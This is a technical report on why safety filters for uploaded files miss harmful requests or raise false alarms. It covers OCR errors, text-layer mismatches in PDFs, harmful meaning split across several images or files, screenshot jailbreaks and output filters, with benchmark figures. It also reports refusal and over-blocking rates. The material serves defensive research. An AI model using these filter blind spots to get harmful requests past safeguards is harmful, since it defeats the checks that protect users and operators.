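When extraction changes the reading order, the error is harder to notice because all the right words are present. For example, a laboratory sheet might have two columns, one for chemicals that staff can store together and one for chemicals that they must keep apart. If extraction mixes up the columns, the dangerous pairs may end up under the heading for safe storage. A text filter could then flag the sheet as dangerous advice even though the page is a correct safety notice. In another document, the same error could break up a harmful instruction so that no sentence in the extracted text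 looks harmful.

A mismatch between the extracted text and the page can cause false refusals as well as missed harmful requests. A user might upload a report whose text layer contains a paragraph that doesn't appear on the page. If the filter blocks the file because of that paragraph, the user has no way to find out why, and rewording the question won't help.

When a product gives the model only one version of a file, its filter might check the other. As of March 2026, for example, the Claude app passed only the text of long PDFs to the model. A filter that checked the page images of such a PDF could block a request that the model would never have received, and would miss one that existed only in the text. The companies don't document which version their filters check, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

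### Scans, handwriting and poor photographs

If the pipeline runs OCR on a scan, any mistakes make the extracted text differ from the page. When the text layer comes from OCR run years ago, its mistakes stay in the file even if current software could read the page much better.

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate. It counts the characters that one would have to substitute ($S$), delete ($D$) or insert ($I$) to turn the output into the correct text, and divides by the number of characters in the correct text ($N$):

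$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds a lot of text that isn't on the page. The word error rate is the same calculation with whole words.

Error rates depend heavily on the material. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages. Most of the images are historical, and 63% are handwritten. The table compares three general models and a Microsoft document service. The last two columns cover sets of clean, modern handwriting with ten images each.

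| System | All printed pages | All handwritten pages | Modern English handwriting | Modern French handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.5% | 31.2% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.9% | 59.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Azure Layout | 30.8% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

On a neat modern letter, the Microsoft service was as accurate as the best general models, but on the harder pages its error rate was much higher than Gemini's. If a product ran its filter on text from conventional OCR and let a strong model read the page directly, the filter and the model would get mostly the same text from neat letters but could get very different text from difficult scans. The high error rates show how far accuracy can fall on unfamiliar scripts and layouts, but they are a poor guide to everyday documents because most users don't upload medieval manuscripts.

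In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) found higher error rates on modern English handwriting. The best of their 13 systems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a character error rate of 16.0%, and GPT-4o had 20.1%. They had removed the samples that were easy for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and most of the models are from 2025 or earlier, so current products should do better on ordinary notes. On Chinese handwriting, the error rate was 10.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 43.9% for GPT-4o, so two models given the same page could extract very different text.

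Character errors tend to cluster in the same words. If 16% of characters were wrong at random, about 58% of five-letter words would contain an error, but the measured word error rate was only 28%. Most words are therefore extracted correctly, which helps a filter that looks at whole sentences. But the misread words may be the unusual ones, and a harmful request often depends on an unusual word, such as the name of a chemical.

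Poor image quality makes text extraction less accurate, even for printed documents. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 generated pages, each in three versions: a clean image, a digitally degraded one, and a real capture such as a phone photograph or a compressed screenshot. Models were scored out of 100 on their combined accuracy on text, formulas and tables. Compared with the clean images, the average score fell by 3.3 points for digital degradation and 11.6 points for real captures.

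| Model | Clean image | Real capture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.0 | 75.3 | −7.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 75.7 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 61.6 | −12.6 |

General vision-language models lost 9.3 points on average, while specialised systems that split the work into several stages lost 14.2. If a product's filter depends on a specialised system, a creased or badly lit photograph would, on average, reduce the filter's reading accuracy more than the model's, and their readings would differ more. The scores cover more than plain text, so they don't directly show how many words were missed.

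### Small errors that change the meaning

A filter can receive the wrong request even when the character error rate is low. If OCR drops the word "not" and the following space from "Do not mix bleach with ammonia", the warning becomes a dangerous instruction. On a page of 2,000 characters, those four missing characters add only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives examples of such errors in real systems. One model left "Hazelnut" out of the ingredients on a photographed menu, and another changed a total of $426,370 to $420,370 on a clean image. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned a growth rate of +11% into 112% on a page with uneven lighting, although it read the clean image and the real photograph correctly. A single test image can therefore make a model seem more or less reliable than it is.

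Errors by language models can also be harder to spot than those of older OCR software. An error such as "COvID" is obvious, but a language model tends to replace an unclear or unusual word with a plausible one. The DAISY Consortium found that Mistral OCR changed the place name Portapique to "Portuguese" in all five of its runs, and that another tool, Marker, changed "denturist" to "dentist" in all seven. *WildHandBench* (2026) similarly reports that models reading handwriting often rely on language patterns instead of what is on the page. People scored 77.1% on that benchmark, higher than any of the 18 models.

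Clear instructions can reduce this problem. When the DAISY Consortium told Gemini Flash 3.5 to copy roughly 70,000 words exactly and leave mistakes alone, the number of verified changes fell from four to between zero and two per run. The remaining changes were small corrections to grammar or spelling. A developer who uses a language model to transcribe uploads for a filter should probably give it similar instructions, since a tidied request may no longer match what the user sent.

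Two studies suggest that such errors affect the steps after OCR. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions by searching a document's OCR text. They found that errors in structure or meaning could cause substantial search failures even when character and word error rates were low. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which examines text that vision-language models invent when reading historical documents, cites earlier research showing that errors in important names disproportionately harm access to documents. A filter that looks for particular names or substances could fail in the same way, but neither study tested one.

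The transcribing model may also refuse to read the page. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to transcribe five of the images, and that its character error rate was 26.7% when those refusals were counted as complete errors. If a product uses such a model to prepare text for a filter, the filter could receive an apology or an empty result instead of the document's text. The product needs a rule for handling refusals, because treating an empty result as harmless would let the page through unchecked.

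### How OCR errors change the attack success rate

The effect of an OCR error depends on whether the filter and the model share it. Suppose that the model reads every page correctly and would fulfil 20% of the harmful requests in a test. The filter works from an OCR transcript and blocks 90% of the requests that survive in it. If $f$ is the share that the model fulfils, $c$ the share that the filter blocks and $r$ the share of requests that survive OCR, then

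$$\text{ASR} = f\,(1 - rc),$$

assuming that the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's refusals. With perfect OCR, the attack success rate is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 2\%$. If only 60% of the requests survive, it rises to $0.2 \times (1 - 0.54) = 9.2\%$, even though the company has changed neither the filter nor the model.

Now suppose that the model receives the same poor transcript as the filter. A request that OCR loses reaches neither of them, so the rate is

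$$\text{ASR} = r f\,(1 - c) = 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1.2\%.$$

This product has the lowest attack success rate of the three, but it fails to read 40% of the test pages. If the company improves it by giving the model the page images directly but keeps running the filter on the old transcript, the attack success rate rises from 1.2% to 9.2%.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the real effect could be smaller. None of the document-reading benchmarks ran a safety filter on its transcripts, and a good classifier may recognise a harmful request despite several misspelled words. A company can measure the effect in its own product by running the filter on both the OCR transcript and a correct, human-typed transcript of the same test pages. Any harmful request that the filter blocks only in the typed version is a miss caused by OCR.

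## Requests spread over several files, sheets or images

A filter that checks text and images one piece at a time can miss a harmful request, even if it receives the same input as the model, because two pieces that are harmless separately may be harmful together. The model usually has both in its context window and can connect them.

### Why checking each part can fail

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the typed message "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the user is thinking about suicide. In the paper's illustration, the model replies cheerfully that it is good to try new things.

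Suppose a filter gives each part $x_i$ of a message a risk score $s(x_i)$ and flags the message when

$$\max_i s(x_i) \ge t,$$

where $t$ is a threshold. To flag the rooftop message, it has to flag either the photograph or the sentence. If it flags the photograph, it will also flag a roofer's question about the same building. If it flags the sentence, it will also flag that sentence under a picture of a parachute. No threshold avoids both mistakes, however accurate the scores are for each part. Adding the scores together would catch some harmful combinations, but it would also flag large uploads of slightly sensitive files.

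A safeguard can miss a request spread over several files at three points in a product. The first is the upload, if the product scans each file as it arrives. A neighbour's holiday dates and a floor plan of their house are both ordinary documents. A question about when the house will be empty makes them look like preparation for a burglary, but the user types it after the scan. The safeguard therefore has to run again when the user sends the question, and check it together with everything else that goes to the model.

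Long documents cause a similar problem when the product searches them and gives the model only the matching chunks. A filter that checks each new chunk separately can miss its connection to a chunk retrieved for an earlier question. It can also raise a false alarm when the heading "Never do any of the following" is in one chunk and the list is in the next, because the list alone looks like dangerous advice. The filter has to check new chunks together with what is already in the context window.

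With spreadsheets, the product itself may create the combination after the files are uploaded. One sheet might list staff numbers and names, and another staff numbers and medical diagnoses, so neither links a diagnosis to a name. If the model writes a program that joins the sheets, that link first appears in the program's output. A summary written by a model could make the same link. The upload scan runs before the output or summary exists, so the filter has to run again before the model uses either one.

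### One image and one typed message

The best controlled evidence on combined meaning comes from VLSU, a benchmark built by researchers at Apple. It contains 8,187 pairs, each with a real image and a typed message, across 15 categories of harm. The researchers had a language model suggest image subjects, retrieved matching pictures from a large collection, and generated a message to suit each picture.

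People then labelled the image, the message and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content deals with a harmful subject for an educational or informative purpose, and a model should answer it helpfully. Of the 27 possible combinations of labels, only 17 occurred, partly because an unsafe message always made the pair unsafe.

One of the researchers labelled the images, and 225 trained annotators labelled the messages and pairs. Three annotators labelled most of these, two labelled the rest, and the majority label counted. Annotators agreed 87% of the time overall and 83% of the time on pairs that were unsafe although each part was safe on its own, so disputed labels are unlikely to explain most of the models' errors on those pairs.

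Palaskar and colleagues asked 17 vision-language models to classify the pairs. Accuracy was around 90% or higher when the parts were clearly unsafe by themselves, but about 20% to 55% when the parts were safe separately but unsafe together. Random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. The published breakdown by pattern covers five of the 17 models.

The low figure comes from few examples. Of the 2,689 unsafe pairs, 2,401 had a message that was already unsafe without the image, so a filter that checked only typed text could in principle catch 89% of them. Only about 40 pairs seem to have combined a safe message and a safe image into an unsafe whole, judging by the number of comparisons between annotators. With 40 examples, a measured accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The drop from 90% is much too large to be due to chance, but the differences between models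 on this pattern could be.

The models also classified each image and message separately. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both parts correctly, so misjudging either part can't explain those errors. The 34% includes false alarms as well as missed harm.

Over-blocking includes both refusing safe or borderline pairs and classifying them as unsafe. Refusals of unsafe pairs count as correct. Models often misclassified pairs as unsafe when one part was unsafe but the whole was not, as with a history question about a disturbing photograph. To see how models would reply to users, the team tested two of them with instructions that stressed either harmlessness or helpfulness.

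| Model | Instruction stressed | Safe pairs refused | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Harmlessness | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Helpfulness | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Harmlessness | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Helpfulness | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

An instruction stressing helpfulness eliminated most of Gemini's refusals of harmless pairs, but Gemini then answered nearly half of the unsafe ones. Palaskar and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between refusing harmless pairs and answering unsafe ones. Qwen's results don't fit that interpretation, because the same instruction made it refuse more harmless pairs and fewer unsafe ones.

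VLSU shows that a model can receive both parts of an example, judge each one correctly and still misjudge the whole. It can't establish how products handle files, or how often this error occurs with five PDFs or a workbook. Each example has only two parts, which go straight to the model without software extracting text, writing a summary, searching a long document or leaving anything out. The messages are short and in English, and the tests don't include a product's filters. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

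### Several images, PDFs and spreadsheets

No published test appears to measure how often finished chat products fulfil harmful requests spread over several PDFs or sheets of a workbook. There is more evidence on sets of images.

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, tested sets of images that are harmless individually but depict something harmful together. One example shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. The test had 287 unsafe sets and 287 safe ones, with no typed text. Four commercial moderation services accept only one image at a time, so the researchers merged each set into a single picture for them. They tested general models with both merged and separate images.

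| System | Images | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Merged | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Baidu moderation | Merged | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| Alibaba moderation | Merged | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Tencent moderation | Merged | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Merged | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Separate | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Merged | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separate | 86.1% | 18.8% |
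| Claude Opus 4.6 | Merged | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| MiShield-8B | Separate | 92.0% | 9.8% |

The moderation services missed at least 70% of the unsafe sets even though they received all the images at once. A filter that receives the whole input can therefore still fail if it can't detect how the parts relate. The form of the input also matters, since all three general models caught fewer unsafe sets when the images were merged.

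MiShield, the researchers' own model, has only 8 billion parameters, but they trained it on other examples from the same dataset, which gives it an advantage over the other models. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude may also have had an advantage, because the team used agreement among them to label some of the data before human checks. Most of the unsafe sets consist of generated images that show a scene, so the results apply more to image moderation than to requests for help.

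*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) reports that five models gave harmful answers more often when a question was spread over several related images than when it was in a single image. The researchers used only questions they had already successfully rewritten for several images, which may have favoured the multi-image version.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) is the closest test of real products with office files. In October 2026, Li gave single Word, Excel and PowerPoint files to four chat assistants and four coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code to complete a task. The files contained misleading information but no harmful requests. Seven of the eight products each reported the number stored in a spreadsheet cell, instead of the different number that Excel displays, in at least nine of ten trials.

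In Li's tests, the route a file took mattered more than the company whose product received it. Across all the files, the tests misled the Claude app in 80% of trials but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in only 24%. The coding agents' logs show that the result depended on how thoroughly the agent inspected the file. An agent could also choose different tools for the same file in different trials, so a product can't predict at upload what such an agent will read.

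### When the pieces don't all arrive

Spreading a request over several files can also make it fail, because the model may never receive all the pieces. One of Li's Word files contained a safety limit that was visible on the page but outside the main body text. Four products left the limit out of their answers in all ten trials, one left it out in six, and the other three always included it. Several products would probably also have missed part of a harmful request placed there.

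The more pieces a request is split into, the more likely search is to miss one. If each of $k$ pieces independently reaches the model with probability $p$, all of them arrive with probability $p^k$. With three pieces and $p = 0.8$, that is 51%. If the model fulfils 20% of the requests that arrive complete, the attack success rate is about 10%. If better search raises $p$ to 0.95, the rate increases to about 17%. In practice the pieces are not independent, since a search that finds one passage may also find others with similar wording.

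This protection may disappear when the developer improves the product for legitimate work, such as comparing three contracts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models refused harmful aims less reliably when they had to infer them from a text, although the ones tested on comparable harmless aims could usually infer those. As with unreadable images, testers can spread harmless tasks over the same files to estimate how much of a low success rate comes from the model losing pieces of the request.

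### Judging the assembled input and the answer

The most direct remedy is to check the full input assembled for the model, and then the answer, which may state in one place what the files only implied together. Checking the assembled input is more practical than checking combinations of files at upload. Twenty files form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, most of which no question will ever bring together. The assembled input needs one check per question, plus another whenever a search or tool adds something.

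These checks cost more as uploads get longer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the cost of filters from the number of tokens that each one reads and writes. Suppose an input filter reads $N$ tokens of input and an output filter reads $M$ tokens of answer. If the filters cost $c$ per token, and the model costs $p_{\text{in}}$ per input token and $p_{\text{out}}$ per output token, the added cost as a share of the model's own cost is about

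$$\frac{c\,(N + M)}{p_{\text{in}}N + p_{\text{out}}M}.$$

As an invented example, suppose filters cost a tenth as much per token as the model's input, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. For a 50-token question with a 500-token answer, the filters add about 2% to the model's cost. With 110,000 tokens of documents attached, they add about 10%, or about 20% if the output filter also has to process the documents to check the answer in context. It would have to process them again for each new question about the same documents, unless it can reuse some of its earlier work.

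The delay depends on when the checks run. A product can check the input while the model starts on its answer, but it has to hold the answer back until the check finishes. The user may notice the wait if the upload is long. Checking the complete answer before showing any of it adds more delay.

A two-stage filter, like OpenAI's monitor for Astra, saves time and money by running a more expensive second check only on what the first check flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four filter systems, including one with separate input and output classifiers and others that evaluate the whole exchange. The version built for production starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations, and then combines the probe with a separate classifier of the exchange. It was the most robust and computationally efficient of the four, and the team considers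 its refusal rates acceptable. The comparison didn't test uploaded files, but a probe of this kind suits them because it uses activations the model has already computed from the assembled input. A first check that examined each file separately could pass all of them, and the second check would never run.

The judge also has to combine the parts well, and instructions alone may not be enough. Palaskar and colleagues told models to assess the image, the message and then the two together before classifying a pair. This raised GPT-4o's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 45.8 to 54.4 out of 100, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.3 to 64.3. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) provides training data for this problem, including 10,115 pairs of examples in which the same typed question is safe with one image and unsafe with another, so a model can't learn the right answers from the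 text alone.

A judge that looks for connections will sometimes see harmful ones that don't exist. In the test by Lv and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% of the unsafe image sets but flagged 33% of the safe ones. If one upload in a thousand were harmful and those rates held, 100,000 uploads would produce about 94 correct flags and 33,000 false ones. The false alarm rate should be lower for ordinary uploads, because some of the test's safe sets looked suspicious, but even a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false flags.

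## Filters that inspect uploads and answers

A company can add safety checks around a model without retraining it. Some look for harmful content in an upload's text or images, or in the finished answer. Others render pages, compare two versions of the text or scan a file's structure to make sure that the content filters and the model process the same document.

### OCR followed by a text classifier

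Before releasing image input for GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI turned many known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether they would still work. Because text searches can't find jailbreaks in this form, the company concluded that it had to rely on the model's own ability to read images.

OpenAI's OCR check, which runs outside the model, scores the words in an image as well as any text the user has typed. OpenAI's example is an image that contains a question about building a bomb. The check is attractive because a company can reuse a classifier it already runs on typed text.

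The evidence for the OCR check is limited. The screenshot test that met OpenAI's 100% refusal target covered the model and the refusal system together, and OpenAI doesn't report separate rates. If the model refused nearly all the screenshots by itself, the OCR check can't have added much.

OCR also finds only words. OpenAI built some test requests by replacing one or two words of a harmful sentence with pictures, such as a knife in place of "kill". OCR would recover such a sentence without its most harmful words. OpenAI responded by training the model to refuse similar examples, and the model then declined 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in internal tests. A hand-drawn chemical structure may contain no words, and filters that rely on OCR can also miss harmful text when OCR misreads scans or handwriting.

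False alarms arise because the extracted words lack context. A screenshot of a threatening message contains the same words whether the user wants to write a similar one or report it to the police, so a classifier that scores only those words treats both users the same way. Scoring the words together with the typed question would help, but OpenAI did not specify in 2023 whether its system did so.

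### Classifiers that read images directly

A classifier that takes the picture itself as input doesn't depend on OCR. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a system that includes one, which applies when a user asks ChatGPT to create or edit a picture. Text classifiers first check the request. A multimodal monitoring model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks all the text and images going into the generator, and later the finished picture. If it finds a violation in any of them, it blocks the picture.

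OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes an added check that analyzes the prompt and the uploaded images together and is meant to catch malicious edits. For example, an instruction to copy a symbol from one picture onto a jacket in another may be harmful only because the symbol belongs to an extremist group and the jacket to a real politician.

OpenAI tested the two 2.5 models, Sunburst and the faster Flare, on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. Unsafe pictures got past every safeguard for 1.09% of the prompts on Sunburst and 1.41% on Flare, compared with 1.64% on Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that the combined analysis helped.

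The results varied by subject. The table gives the figures for Sunburst. The last column divides the blocked share by the sum of the blocked and unsafe shares, which roughly measures how much of the remaining danger the filters removed.

| Subject | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked, as a share of blocked and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
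| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

Wrongdoing is probably the closest of these subjects to a request for harmful instructions, and the filters did worst on it. The percentages correspond to 25 blocked and 7 unsafe pictures from 245 prompts, so the 78% has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 89%, all below the overall figure. The filters likely did worse here because a sexual or bloody picture is easy to recognise by sight, whereas a diagram of a crime may look like any other diagram.

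These tests used only adversarial prompts, so they can't measure false alarms. Neither card reports how often the monitor blocks harmless requests. OpenAI says the precision of its biological-risk monitor for images is comparable to that of its text systems, but gives no figure.

The cards also don't cover PDFs or office files, so we can't tell from them whether a similar monitor checks documents that users attach to an ordinary chat. They do show that a company can run a multimodal classifier on uploaded images at ChatGPT's scale.

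Images 2.6, which followed in November, can also make animations. According to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI warned that a violation can lie in the movement or order of the frames, so checking each frame separately misses it. The company set some stricter limits for animations but acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect. Filters that check a document one piece at a time can likewise miss a violation that appears only when the pieces are read together.

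#### The cost of human review

When a classifier's decision has serious consequences for the user, people usually have to check it. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, it examines an image's visual features rather than only comparing files with a database of known images, so it can also find new ones. In OpenAI's own evaluation, it flagged 48% fewer images than the existing system while finding about as many abusive ones.

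Reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's flags on images from real use, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. If the figures for the new and older systems apply to the same kind of images, the new tool raises 28 false flags for every 72 correct ones, while the older system would have raised about 120.

UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports that people must still review the tool's results. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company bans users who try to upload such material and reports them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Without review, a false flag could lead to a report that does an innocent user great harm. Mistakes are less harmful when a filter only withholds an answer.

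### Rendering every page before reading it

A pipeline can avoid mismatches between a PDF's page and its text layer by converting every page to an image and using only the images. Text that doesn't appear on the page then reaches neither the filter nor the model. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against such mismatches, provided the product applies it to every document.

The researchers' best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3, which was exposed to 12 of the 25 kinds of mismatch through the developer API but to none in Google's web chat. They could observe only the answers, which were what one would expect if the web chat renders document pages.

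They then padded the test documents with harmless pages. The web chat still blocked all 25 mismatches at 40 and 80 pages, but at 120 pages it was exposed to 21, including every case of replaced or hidden text. The product had apparently switched to extracting text without notifying the user. Liu and Ming suggest cost as a likely reason. The API was exposed to only 12 mismatches, so the web chat probably handled long documents differently. Tests that used only one-page files would have found no failures in the web chat.

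The page images have to replace the extracted text, because a model that receives both may still answer from the faulty text.

A request for help with a weapon is just as legible after the page is rendered as a picture, so the product still needs a content filter or a model that refuses. Rendering also discards some useful text, such as the chart descriptions that authors store in a PDF for blind readers.

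The largest drawback is computing time. With the open-source programs Poppler and Tesseract, the researchers' desktop computer took more than 20 seconds on average to render an academic paper and run OCR on it. At that speed, one such machine would need at least 23 days to process 100,000 papers. A company can shorten the wait by dividing the pages among many machines, but it still has to pay for the processing.

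### Comparing the extracted text with the rendered page

A more thorough approach is to extract the text from the PDF, render the pages and read them with OCR or a vision-language model, then check that the two versions agree. In principle, this could find all four families of mismatch, including the 14 cases in which the page hides nothing. Liu and Ming propose such a check as a long-term direction but did not build or test one, so its error rates are unknown.

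OCR mistakes would make it difficult to set a threshold for a check that compares a page's OCR output with its text layer. At a character error rate of 2%, the OCR output for a 2,000-character page will differ from the text layer by about 40 characters, even if the text layer matches the visible page. The check has to allow for at least 40 differences to avoid flagging ordinary pages, so it would miss a dropped "not".

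Comparing the meaning of the two versions might work better. A language model could list the claims in each and look for any that appear in only one. This would add cost, and the model would make mistakes of its own, especially since language models tend to correct unusual words when they read a page.

Some differences between the text layer and the visible page are legitimate. The text layer may include a description for screen readers, or join a word that the page splits across two lines. Others are accidental, like the 175 wrong letters in the Canadian inquiry's report, which a strict comparison would flag even though nobody had tampered with the file. Liu and Ming argue that the two versions don't always have to match. The pipeline should determine which differences are acceptable and block the rest.

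A company may not need to compare the two versions of an upload to catch a user's own harmful request. It can run its content filter on each version and block the upload if either contains the request, which avoids setting a threshold for how much the versions may differ. This would not catch a changed figure in an invoice, because neither version looks harmful, so comparison is more valuable against prompt injection and falsified documents. Both methods include rendering, so both are at least as slow as rendering alone.

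### Scanning the structure of a file

A structural scanner, also called a static scanner, reads the instructions inside a PDF without drawing the pages. It checks for features that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, but it doesn't analyze the meaning of the text.

Some products already use simple rules of this kind to remove hidden text. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, the only extractor in their study that advertises filters against prompt injection in PDFs. Its filters stopped three of the 11 kinds of hidden text and were not designed for replaced text or changed reading order. OpenAI's handling of PDFs seems to have improved in a similarly narrow way. GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18 mismatches, three fewer than GPT-5.4, and all three improvements concerned hidden text.

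Filters also differ in how small a piece of text they can remove. Kimi K2.6's pipeline suppressed most hidden paragraphs that stood alone, but it often let through a few hidden characters next to visible text. A stricter rule that deleted all invisible text would make many ordinary scans unsearchable, because OCR programs commonly store the text of a scanned page as invisible text over the picture.

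Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that flags suspicious files without changing them. It averaged less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same machine. They ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 papers from security and AI conferences. A "high-confidence" finding means that a feature directly changes the extracted text or closely matches one of the 25 known cases, not that the file is malicious.

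| Type of mismatch | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high confidence | Academic papers, any finding | Academic papers, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Changed reading order | 1.53% | 0.00% | 3.08% | 0.00% |
| Wrongly decoded characters | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

The scanner flagged 6.81% of the academic papers for font decoding alone. The researchers checked 30 of these findings at random, and all were harmless. Scientists often write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system whose PDFs may lack the information that links each drawn character to a letter. The pages look normal, but text-extraction software has to infer some of the text.

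A product that blocked every file flagged for font decoding would reject about one academic paper in 15 but only one web PDF in 400. A university would therefore get far more false alarms than a shop using the same software. If 10 of 100,000 uploaded papers had deliberately altered fonts and the scanner caught them all, they would make up only about 0.15% of the papers it flagged.

The scanner's ability to catch new problems is uncertain. It flagged all 25 of the study's test files, but the researchers had written its rules for those cases. It also flagged five of seven samples from an independent toolkit, missing two that used techniques outside the 25 cases. The conference's reviewers, whose assessment accompanies the paper, objected that a company can't adjust the rules to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. They added that a flagged PDF may be safe to give to a model.

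More importantly, an ordinary PDF with a harmful request in plain view would pass the scanner, because its text layer matches the page. The scanner can't replace a content filter. It can help a company decide which files need slower treatment, which is how Liu and Ming recommend using it. If scanning takes $t_s$ seconds, rendering and OCR take $t_r$, and the scanner flags a share $q$ of files, the average time per file is

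$$t = t_s + q\,t_r.$$

At most 10% of the academic papers triggered any rule, so the average time is about $0.3 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.3$ seconds, almost nine times faster than rendering everything. At most 2.7% of web PDFs did, so their average would be about 0.8 seconds if they take as long to render. However, a file with a mismatch that the scanner doesn't recognise would skip the slower check.

### Filters on the answer

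An output filter that judges only the reply works the same way for every upload format, so it can block instructions for making a weapon even when every check on the upload has failed. It also covers file formats that the company adds later, because the filter doesn't need new software to read them.

OpenAI's April card for its image generator includes a rare comparison of checks on the prompt and checks on the finished picture. Its testers collected pictures that violated the company's policies, identifying them by the consensus of ten automated judgements. They then measured which of these pictures each check would have caught.

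| Mode | Violating pictures | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the picture | Caught by at least one check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 464 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The check on the picture caught more than the check on the prompt in both modes. Its advantage was greater in thinking mode, perhaps because the model added material that wasn't in the prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the picture check, since the sample consists of pictures that broke the rules, whatever the prompt looked like. Checking a picture also differs from checking a written answer, so the percentages may not apply to chat.

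Although 12.5% of violations were missed in thinking mode, unsafe pictures got past both checks in 0.84% of attempts, compared with 0.87% in standard mode. OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so it produced far fewer violations.

Using both checks helped because they mostly missed different pictures. In standard mode, 27 pictures escaped both checks, compared with about 20 if their misses had been unrelated. In thinking mode, 58 escaped both, compared with about 56.

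An output filter reduces the format gap but may not remove it. Suppose the model fulfils a share $f_g$ of harmful requests in format $g$, the input filter blocks a share $c_g$ of those, and the output filter blocks a share $o$ of the harmful answers that remain. Then

$$\text{ASR}_g = f_g\,(1-c_g)\,(1-o).$$

A good output filter can hide a serious fault in the checks on uploads. For example, an input filter might block 90% of harmful requests when they are typed but none in screenshots, and the model might fulfil 20% of those that get through. Without an output filter, the attack success rates would be 2% for typed requests and 20% for screenshots, a gap of 18 points. An output filter that blocks 80% of harmful answers would lower the rates to 0.4% and 4%. The gap would then be only 3.6 points, but screenshots would still succeed ten times as often as typed requests.

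A filter that reads only the answer will also miss some answers that are harmful only in combination with the upload. A user might attach a plan for a crime and ask what is wrong with it. The reply, "Step 4 should come before step 3", is meaningless without the plan. The company can give the filter the upload as well, but then the filter depends on the same file conversion it was supposed to avoid.

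False alarms are likely when people ask for a translation, summary or transcript of disturbing material. A court interpreter who uploads a threatening letter needs an answer that contains the threat. A filter that checks only the translation may block it, even though the threat came from the letter and not from the user or the model.

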